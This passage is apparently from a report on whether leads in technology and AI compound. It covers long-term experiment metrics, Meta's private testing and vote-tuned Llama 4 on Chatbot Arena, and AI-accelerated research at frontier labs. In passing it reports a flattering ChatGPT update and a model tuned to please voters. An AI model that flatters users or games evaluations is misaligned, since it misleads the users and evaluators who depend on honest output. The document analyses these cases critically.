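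The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including changes to content quality, aggressive ways of making money from games, and pricing. Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and ad-filled, low-quality pages for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than before by three months. In both cases, relying on a short test would have led the company to choose the worse product. Flattery in a chatbot seems to belong in this group, since it lowers quality but people enjoy it at first.

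A short test can get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. Pinterest found that showing notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run. Other effects grow over time. Changes to social media ranking, for example, take around a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily use. If an effect builds up smoothly at that rate, only about 15% of it is visible after a week. By the sample-size rule of thumb, a one-week test then needs about 45 times as many people as a test that measured the full effect. Companies with few users therefore have to run longer tests or miss long-run effects.

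Sigerson and colleagues recommend that companies run at least some experiments for much longer than usual, because even a few long experiments show whether short-term measures are reliable. They also recommend that companies with enough past experiments use them to learn which short-term measures predict long-term results, instead of relying only on patterns in ordinary usage data. Those patterns are misleading because people with a lot of free time are more active this week and also more likely to be around next year, whatever the company changes. In a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora, methods that relied on such patterns sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

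If a company doesn't have enough long experiments, the experts suggest measuring the outcome it wants over a shorter period, such as using daily users this week as a guide to daily users in six months. They found this simple measure hard to beat, and managers are more likely to trust a number they can understand.

The review also warns that teams can game short-term metrics. Suppose people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a link that held in past experiments only because nobody was trying to exploit it. A team could send everybody a notification on the seventh day, which would raise the short-term number without making anyone more likely to stay.

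These recommendations would not have been enough to catch HH. Sigerson and colleagues are concerned with long-term business results, and a flattering chatbot might keep people coming back for years. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the problems, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. But a longer test of how often people return could still lead OpenAI to choose the wrong model. OpenAI would also have to measure how users are doing, which is slower and more expensive than counting visits.

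Good long-term measurement could become an advantage that is hard to copy, because few platforms have enough long experiments to learn from and a rival can't buy two years of results. But the experts found that a measure learned from one kind of experiment often fails on another, and that lessons from old notification tests go out of date as the notifications change. Chatbots have changed much faster than notifications, so a long record of how people responded to GPT-4o may not help much in predicting how they will respond to an agent that works for hours on its own.

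## Meta's 27 private models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

OpenAI chose between versions of ChatGPT by testing them on its own users. Developers can also test unreleased models on the public through Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By 2025 the resulting ranking was among the most closely watched in AI. That March, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private models on the site. The model Meta then advertised ranked second, but the one it released to the public ranked 32nd.

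### How votes become a score

Arena scores models so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes between the two, and a model 20 points ahead about 53%. Arena uses these scores because counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, its standard error is roughly 10 points. Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

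### Finding the private models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated Chatbot Arena after noticing that their own model seemed to appear less often than others. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and credited a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

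*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought its total to 43. The counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The period also covered Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so the count may understate testing by companies with launches at other times. Private testing was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published by LMArena, as the site was then called, reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside 400 public ones.

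Arena gave the developer each private model's score and then removed the model from the site. The developer could release the best model and keep the other scores private.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Random error puts some scores above the true score and some below, and the company publishes the highest. On average, the highest of 27 is 2.0 standard errors above the true score, so with a standard error of 10 points the company gains 20 points without improving anything. Worthless trading rules look profitable for the same reason when a researcher tests enough of them. The average gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.6 standard errors for the best of two to 2.2 for the best of 50.

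Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a difference. But a company that can publish either score will publish the higher one.

Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing a better model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the real share of the winner's lead as the variance in true quality divided by the total variance in the scores. The table applies this formula to 27 versions with a standard error of 10 points, measuring all leads against the average version.

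| Spread in true quality (standard deviation) | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck | True lead of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 40 |

The real part is always smaller than the lead in the last column, because noise sometimes makes the company pick the wrong version. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats that loss and an inflated score as separate problems, and correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

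Cohere submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

Singh and colleagues overstate how much selection helps, or at least state it inconsistently. They write in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations that depend on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and Arena objects that the assumed variation was arbitrary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives 14 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. Arena would attribute any larger gain to better models.

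Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 similar versions can amount to only 5 to 19 independent tries, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. That applies mainly to tests with fixed questions. On Arena, different people put different questions to each version, so the errors were probably closer to independent.

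Leaderboards also overstate the winner's performance when nobody tests privately, because many models are competing. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks on which two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. They estimate that this score is 0.9 percentage points too high, slightly more than the 0.8 points by which the median new record on that test in 2025 beat the old one.

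### More models bring more data

Private models also gave their developers questions from real users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena replied that open models had 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% combined share that Singh and colleagues estimate for the open-weight and open-source models.

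A developer received more data if it had more models on the site, if Arena showed them more often, or if it ran them on its own servers, where it could record every question. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A high rank therefore brought more data, which could help a developer rank higher still. This effect is a source of *f* in the lead equation.

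To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained the same small model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers to 500 Arena questions against those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
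|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, raising a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points, ten times what luck adds to the score of the best of 27 identical versions. Arena objects that the test used a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues respond that the test's rankings closely match Arena's. They also found that 7.3% of the questions people asked in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, which would help a developer that had seen them.

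The MMLU scores matter more for lasting dominance, and they didn't rise, so the data made the model better at pleasing Arena's voters but not more knowledgeable. Large developers would probably gain less from the data than this small model did, because they already have plenty of conversations with their own users.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied favoring anyone. It said any developer could test as many versions as its systems could handle, and that large companies tested more because they built more models. It had helped Cohere test nine models that year. It also pointed to a March 2024 policy in which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, said it would list only publicly released models. That rule has a sensible purpose, but it also allowed companies to keep their losing scores private.

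Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private models at a time, such as three. Arena did neither, but it promised to disclose that developers may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in late October 2026, are stricter about what happens after testing:

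- If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- A developer that wants a score published before the full release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If it turns out to be different, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.
- Developers may still test several versions, withdraw any of them and receive conversation data to help improve their models.

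New votes reduce the part of a winning score that came from luck. If the score starts 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, another 2,400 votes reduce the error to about 7 points, even if Arena keeps the old votes in the total. Having more versions to choose from is still an advantage. If the versions' true scores have a spread of 10 points, the best-scoring of 27 is really about 14 points better than average, and the best-scoring of three about 6. That 8-point difference is a small gain from building 24 more versions, since the better model would win only about 51% of votes against the other.

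### Which Llama 4 did voters see?

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on the first weekend of April 2025. In its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard. That put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers soon noticed that the Maverick tested on Arena wasn't the version people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's own documents described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and that they would update their rules. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions, and denied a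 separate rumor that it had trained its models on test questions.

The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the operators adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, Maverick dropped from second to fifth. They then tested the standard version separately, and it ranked 32nd by April 12.

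Luck can't explain the 30-place fall, because these were two different models, and Meta had successfully tuned one of them to win votes. Like ChatGPT's flattering update, that model did well on a measure of what people like at first sight.

The released Maverick was a reasonable model, though. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. The Decoder also warned against reading too much into 32nd place, because the scores were close together and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older competitors. But Maverick did badly with long documents, answering 28.1% of questions correctly on one test, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

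Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

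### What the high rank was worth

Building and testing many versions helped Meta reach second place, but it held that place for only days and its reputation suffered. How much the 27 tests contributed is unknown, because Meta never published their scores. Voters might have liked the chat version just as much if Meta had submitted it alone. We also can't tell from this episode how long a rank won this way would normally last, because Meta lost its place after people noticed that the model it released wasn't the one it had tested. A company that released the model it had tested might have kept its rank longer.

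Other leads on the site were short too. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues suspect that both companies had several versions ready, which would explain how Google could retake first place in a day. If so, each company's private testing was offsetting the other's.

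Meta did get back near the top by other means. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work that began in the summer of 2025. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's strongest new model scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis bases on a combination of standard tests. In mid-October 2026, that score tied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Llama 4 Maverick, released 18 months earlier, is now 160th of 248 models in Epoch AI's ranking.

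Meta credits much of the improvement to larger and stronger base models, which developers build before fine-tuning for particular uses. It compared Muse Wonder Full with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had trained them for and on unfamiliar ones. The new model did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its scores on the familiar ones predicted. That is closer to real progress than a version tuned to please voters, although Meta chose the tasks and ran the comparison. Meta trained the model in a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, so the company's recovery looks mostly like *e*, the part of the lead equation that money can buy.

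## Frontier AI developers: using each model to build the next

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sell a product that can write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Each improvement to the product can therefore speed up the research behind the next one, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In most of the earlier cases, the product a company tested, such as Bing's results page or a shoe ad, couldn't help with the testing.

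The developer with the best model would also have the best research assistant, which could make *f* in the lead equation much larger than it was in web search, where Google's extra data was worth little. But its rivals copy what it finds and have AI agents of their own. A lead compounds only if the leader gains more from its agents than rivals gain from theirs and from copying.

### How the loop works

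Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn more from the same text if it saw the easy examples first. Testing this on a full-size model would cost too much, so the researcher trains two small models, one with the new order and one without, and compares their scores. If the new order helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, checks that it works alongside other recent changes, and adds it to the plan for the next big training run. These trials use experiment compute, the computing power a developer devotes to research rather than to a model's final training or to serving users.

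Experiments take up much more computing power than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research spending went to final training runs. Budgets have grown since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to experiments.

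AI agents can help with almost every step of an experiment, including writing the code, starting the run, finding and fixing faults, and summarizing the results. If the same researchers can then try more ideas each week, the next model should arrive sooner or be better. The developer's own staff can use that model before anyone else, and they can use it to build the one after.

People still seem to direct most of the experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development.

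### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updated the figures. The table combines the two reports, taking the November figures from the account in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

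| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

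The definition behind the last row may not be exactly the same in both months. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The heaviest users spend far more than the median. In August, one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 of AI a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives $23,000 as the top figure in the November report. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the growth from OpenAI's data, and a rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits that rate.

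Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Planning what to research made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

They have taken over a lot of troubleshooting, though. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

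### Why these figures don't measure research output

These numbers don't measure how much agents will improve OpenAI's next model. Spending and running time are inputs. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

The success rates come closer, but they cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of those tasks changed between March and October. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and one delegated task in ten is easy, the overall rate is 24%. If people then learn what agents are good at, and easy tasks grow to 65% of what they delegate, the overall rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's agents almost certainly did improve, but the doubling could overstate the improvement.

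Speeding up one step speeds up the whole process only until another step becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, its model Claude led 26% of that research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and tasks are weighted by how long they would take a person. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go at most 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). But Claude also helps with the other 74%, and it does work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

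Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, has used similar reasoning to interpret a jump in how much code Anthropic's staff produce. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and all the other work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. A much larger rise in code therefore means either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers may well be more than twice as productive as before, but others at METR disagree.

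Researchers at OpenAI value their agents. The company asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% could then do the whole team's work, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial with older AI tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

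The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment. In OpenAI's interviews, staff said people came up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If agents keep contributing such insights, they will do more of the work that was hardest to automate.

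In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) interviewed Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, about what the companies had published by September. Denain saw some evidence that researchers were getting a lot of value from agents, but no strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. Even the rise in spending might partly come from people moving work from ChatGPT, which the figures may not have counted, to Codex, which they did count. He suggested looking instead for sudden jumps in how much a developer gets out of each chip.

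### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best independent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

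METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

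When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the index understates how good Anthropic's models are.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it thought other factors mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But the index mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, and progress on these may not carry over to open-ended work.

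Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the most likely figure just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

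### When a speed-up would sustain itself

Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. To tell a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration, define software efficiency as the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed number of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and by about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

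Now suppose AI agents do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, which doubles research effort per month. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up if the extra agents more than make up for the extra difficulty, which happens when *r* is above 1.

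The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

At 0.7, full automation still gives a large jump at the start, because agents do the work of many more researchers. Progress then slows, even though AI is doing everything. At 2.0, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, until software approaches a physical limit.

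Nobody knows *r* precisely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the median, the loop would sustain itself, but the range runs from a quick slowdown to an explosion.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. For example, if each gain in AI produced a further gain one-fifth as large, the effect would die out after adding a total of 25% to the original gain.

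Naam argued in September 2026 that AI developers already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that progress showed no sign of running away. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had sped up. That weakens one of his points, though a weak feedback loop would also produce a one-time jump to a faster pace. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

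### When chips run short

The table assumed that doubling the number of agents doubles the amount of research. In practice, agents need chips to run experiments and can't learn from an experiment until they get its results. OpenAI expects access to chips to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor can come from people or AI:

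**speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. With a fixed number of chips, this formula would require *r* to be above about 1.8, instead of 1, for the loop to sustain itself, so a value of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

It also changes the interpretation of METR's result. For extra labor alone to make progress 1.9 times as fast, AI would have to multiply labor by about 3.2. But a company whose researchers get more done has a reason to buy them more chips. If labor and research compute both grew, multiplying each by 1.9 would be enough. The extra labor alone would then have made progress 1.42 times as fast, less than half of the total speed-up. This is why Tadepalli can attribute under 50% of the acceleration to AI while METR attributes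 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips that run experiments.

An episode at OpenAI shows that researchers have plenty of uses for spare chips. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models.

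The limit may be weaker than the formula implies. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, and the hurdle moves back toward 1. AI can also improve the chips and the code that runs on them. OpenAI says its models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and in some selected tests code written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts.

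Data from the companies hasn't settled whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis researchers largely could, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they couldn't. The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve.

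A better model also brings in revenue that can buy more chips, as the first section noted. But a rival with rich backers can buy chips without having the best model, so only part of this effect belongs in *f*.

### Using the next model before anyone else

Public benchmarks don't capture the lead a developer gets from models it hasn't released. In early September 2026, just after GPT-6 Astra came out, the head of Codex at OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. His team had become so much more productive that it brought some plans for mid-2027 forward by six months. OpenAI was already training Astra-class models in July, so the private period probably lasted at least six weeks.

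Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether a lead of this kind grows faster than it spreads to rivals. A developer might use each unreleased model to build its successor before competitors have matched the previous one, renewing its lead each time. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that a significantly more capable model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, with around 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI was already using its next model when competitors had only just gained access to Astra.

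Private use also protects a lead. Rivals can buy access to a public model, study it and train on its answers, but they can't do this with a model kept inside the company. In the lead equation, holding a model back may therefore both raise *f* and lower *s*. But the developer gives up revenue while it waits, and a rival may release something as good first. Some developers have begun to limit how soon they use new models for research, which the next section covers.

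Sottiaux works for OpenAI and was speaking about software products, so his post is weak evidence about AI research. A team that ships products six months early has clearly gained something, but to demonstrate compounding, OpenAI would have to show that using Astra early improved its next model more than rivals' own unreleased models improved theirs. Google, Anthropic and Meta presumably have unreleased models too.

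### How far behind are the followers?

The simplest way to measure a lead is follower lag, the time a rival's model takes to match a score the leading model has already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones on an index that combines many tests. The lag for each open model is the number of days between the first time a public proprietary model scored at least as high and the open model's release.

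| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had grown from 64 days to 93 only because no better open model came out in the intervening 29 days. It grows by a day each day and drops when the next strong open model arrives, so its length on any one date depends partly on luck.

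There's no clear trend in these figures. Llama 3.1 was about as close to the leader in 2024 as Kimi was in 2026, even though the leaders had become far more capable. If a lead in AI research had been compounding throughout that time, the lag should have grown.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that followers are getting faster. It divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. In each, a leading developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, and then others work out what it did. In each new era, open models took half as long to match the first proprietary model as they had in the era before.

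The two findings are consistent because by the time followers match the first model of an era, the leader has usually improved on it. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long a big discovery stays exclusive, which is closer to *s*. Raschka's measure also includes what the leader has learned since the discovery.

Benchmark scores can also make followers seem closer to the leader than they are. Cloutier and colleagues say that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its good scores, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue soar. Developers can also tune a model for a particular ranking, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4. Followers may therefore lag further behind in usefulness than in scores. The lag is certainly longer when the leader has a better private model, since Raschka counts only public ones.

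### How followers catch up

Research experiments usually fail, so knowing which ones worked is valuable. If one idea in ten improves a model, a company that learns which one can skip testing the other nine.

Followers sometimes learn this from publications. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but it didn't publish its method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model, so other companies could start from DeepSeek's method instead of guessing at OpenAI's. Open models also spread knowledge because other companies can build on them directly, as Cursor did with Kimi.

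Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. When Meta rebuilt its AI work in 2025, it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Renaissance Technologies kept its secrets partly by binding its researchers with strict contracts, but most leading American AI developers are based in California, where courts generally won't enforce an agreement not to work for a competitor. Trade secret law still applies, but it is hard to stop people from using what they remember about which experiments failed.

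The third route is distillation. A follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can then learn from the finished model without repeating the experiments behind it. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and MiniMax of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation.

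Developers can slow all this down by publishing less, and Anthropic's redactions are an example. According to METR, the company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use the information, and that it can keep at least some of it secret for a while.

Computing power can't explain who catches up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By Greenblatt's formula, seven times as much research compute with the same labor would make progress about 2.4 times as fast. Yet the best open model is Chinese and about three months behind, while Amazon, which has enormous data centers, released a model almost six months behind. National totals don't show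 how much compute any one company has, but a developer that copies well seems to need far less than one that has to discover everything itself.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

If followers stay exactly 93 days behind the leader, the gap in ability between their models and the leader's grows when progress speeds up, because the leader improves more in those 93 days.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The last two rows below show what would happen if the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's estimate for all developers together, or 1.9, its estimate for Anthropic.

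| Pace of progress | Points per year | Gap after a 93-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 1.5 points |
| Leading models since September 2024 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 26.6 | 6.8 |

For comparison, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 4.4 points more than OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier. A follower would trail by about a third of that difference at the slowest pace in the table and by one and a half times that difference at the fastest, even though it would be the same number of days behind. The leading score does seem to be accelerating. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, while a steady rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024 would have reached only about 167.

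METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time, is a more intuitive measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that it was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. With threefold annual growth, a 93-day lead means the leader can handle tasks 1.3 times as long as the follower can. With tenfold growth, they are 1.8 times as long. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, which would shrink the gap.

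A lead compounds into lasting dominance only if the follower's lag grows. This widening isn't compounding in that sense, because the follower reaches every level the leader reached, and gets the same research help from its agents, three months later. If Anthropic had really been improving 1.9 times as fast for a year while its followers stayed at the old pace, a 93-day lag would have grown to about 222 days. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a year after the acceleration began.

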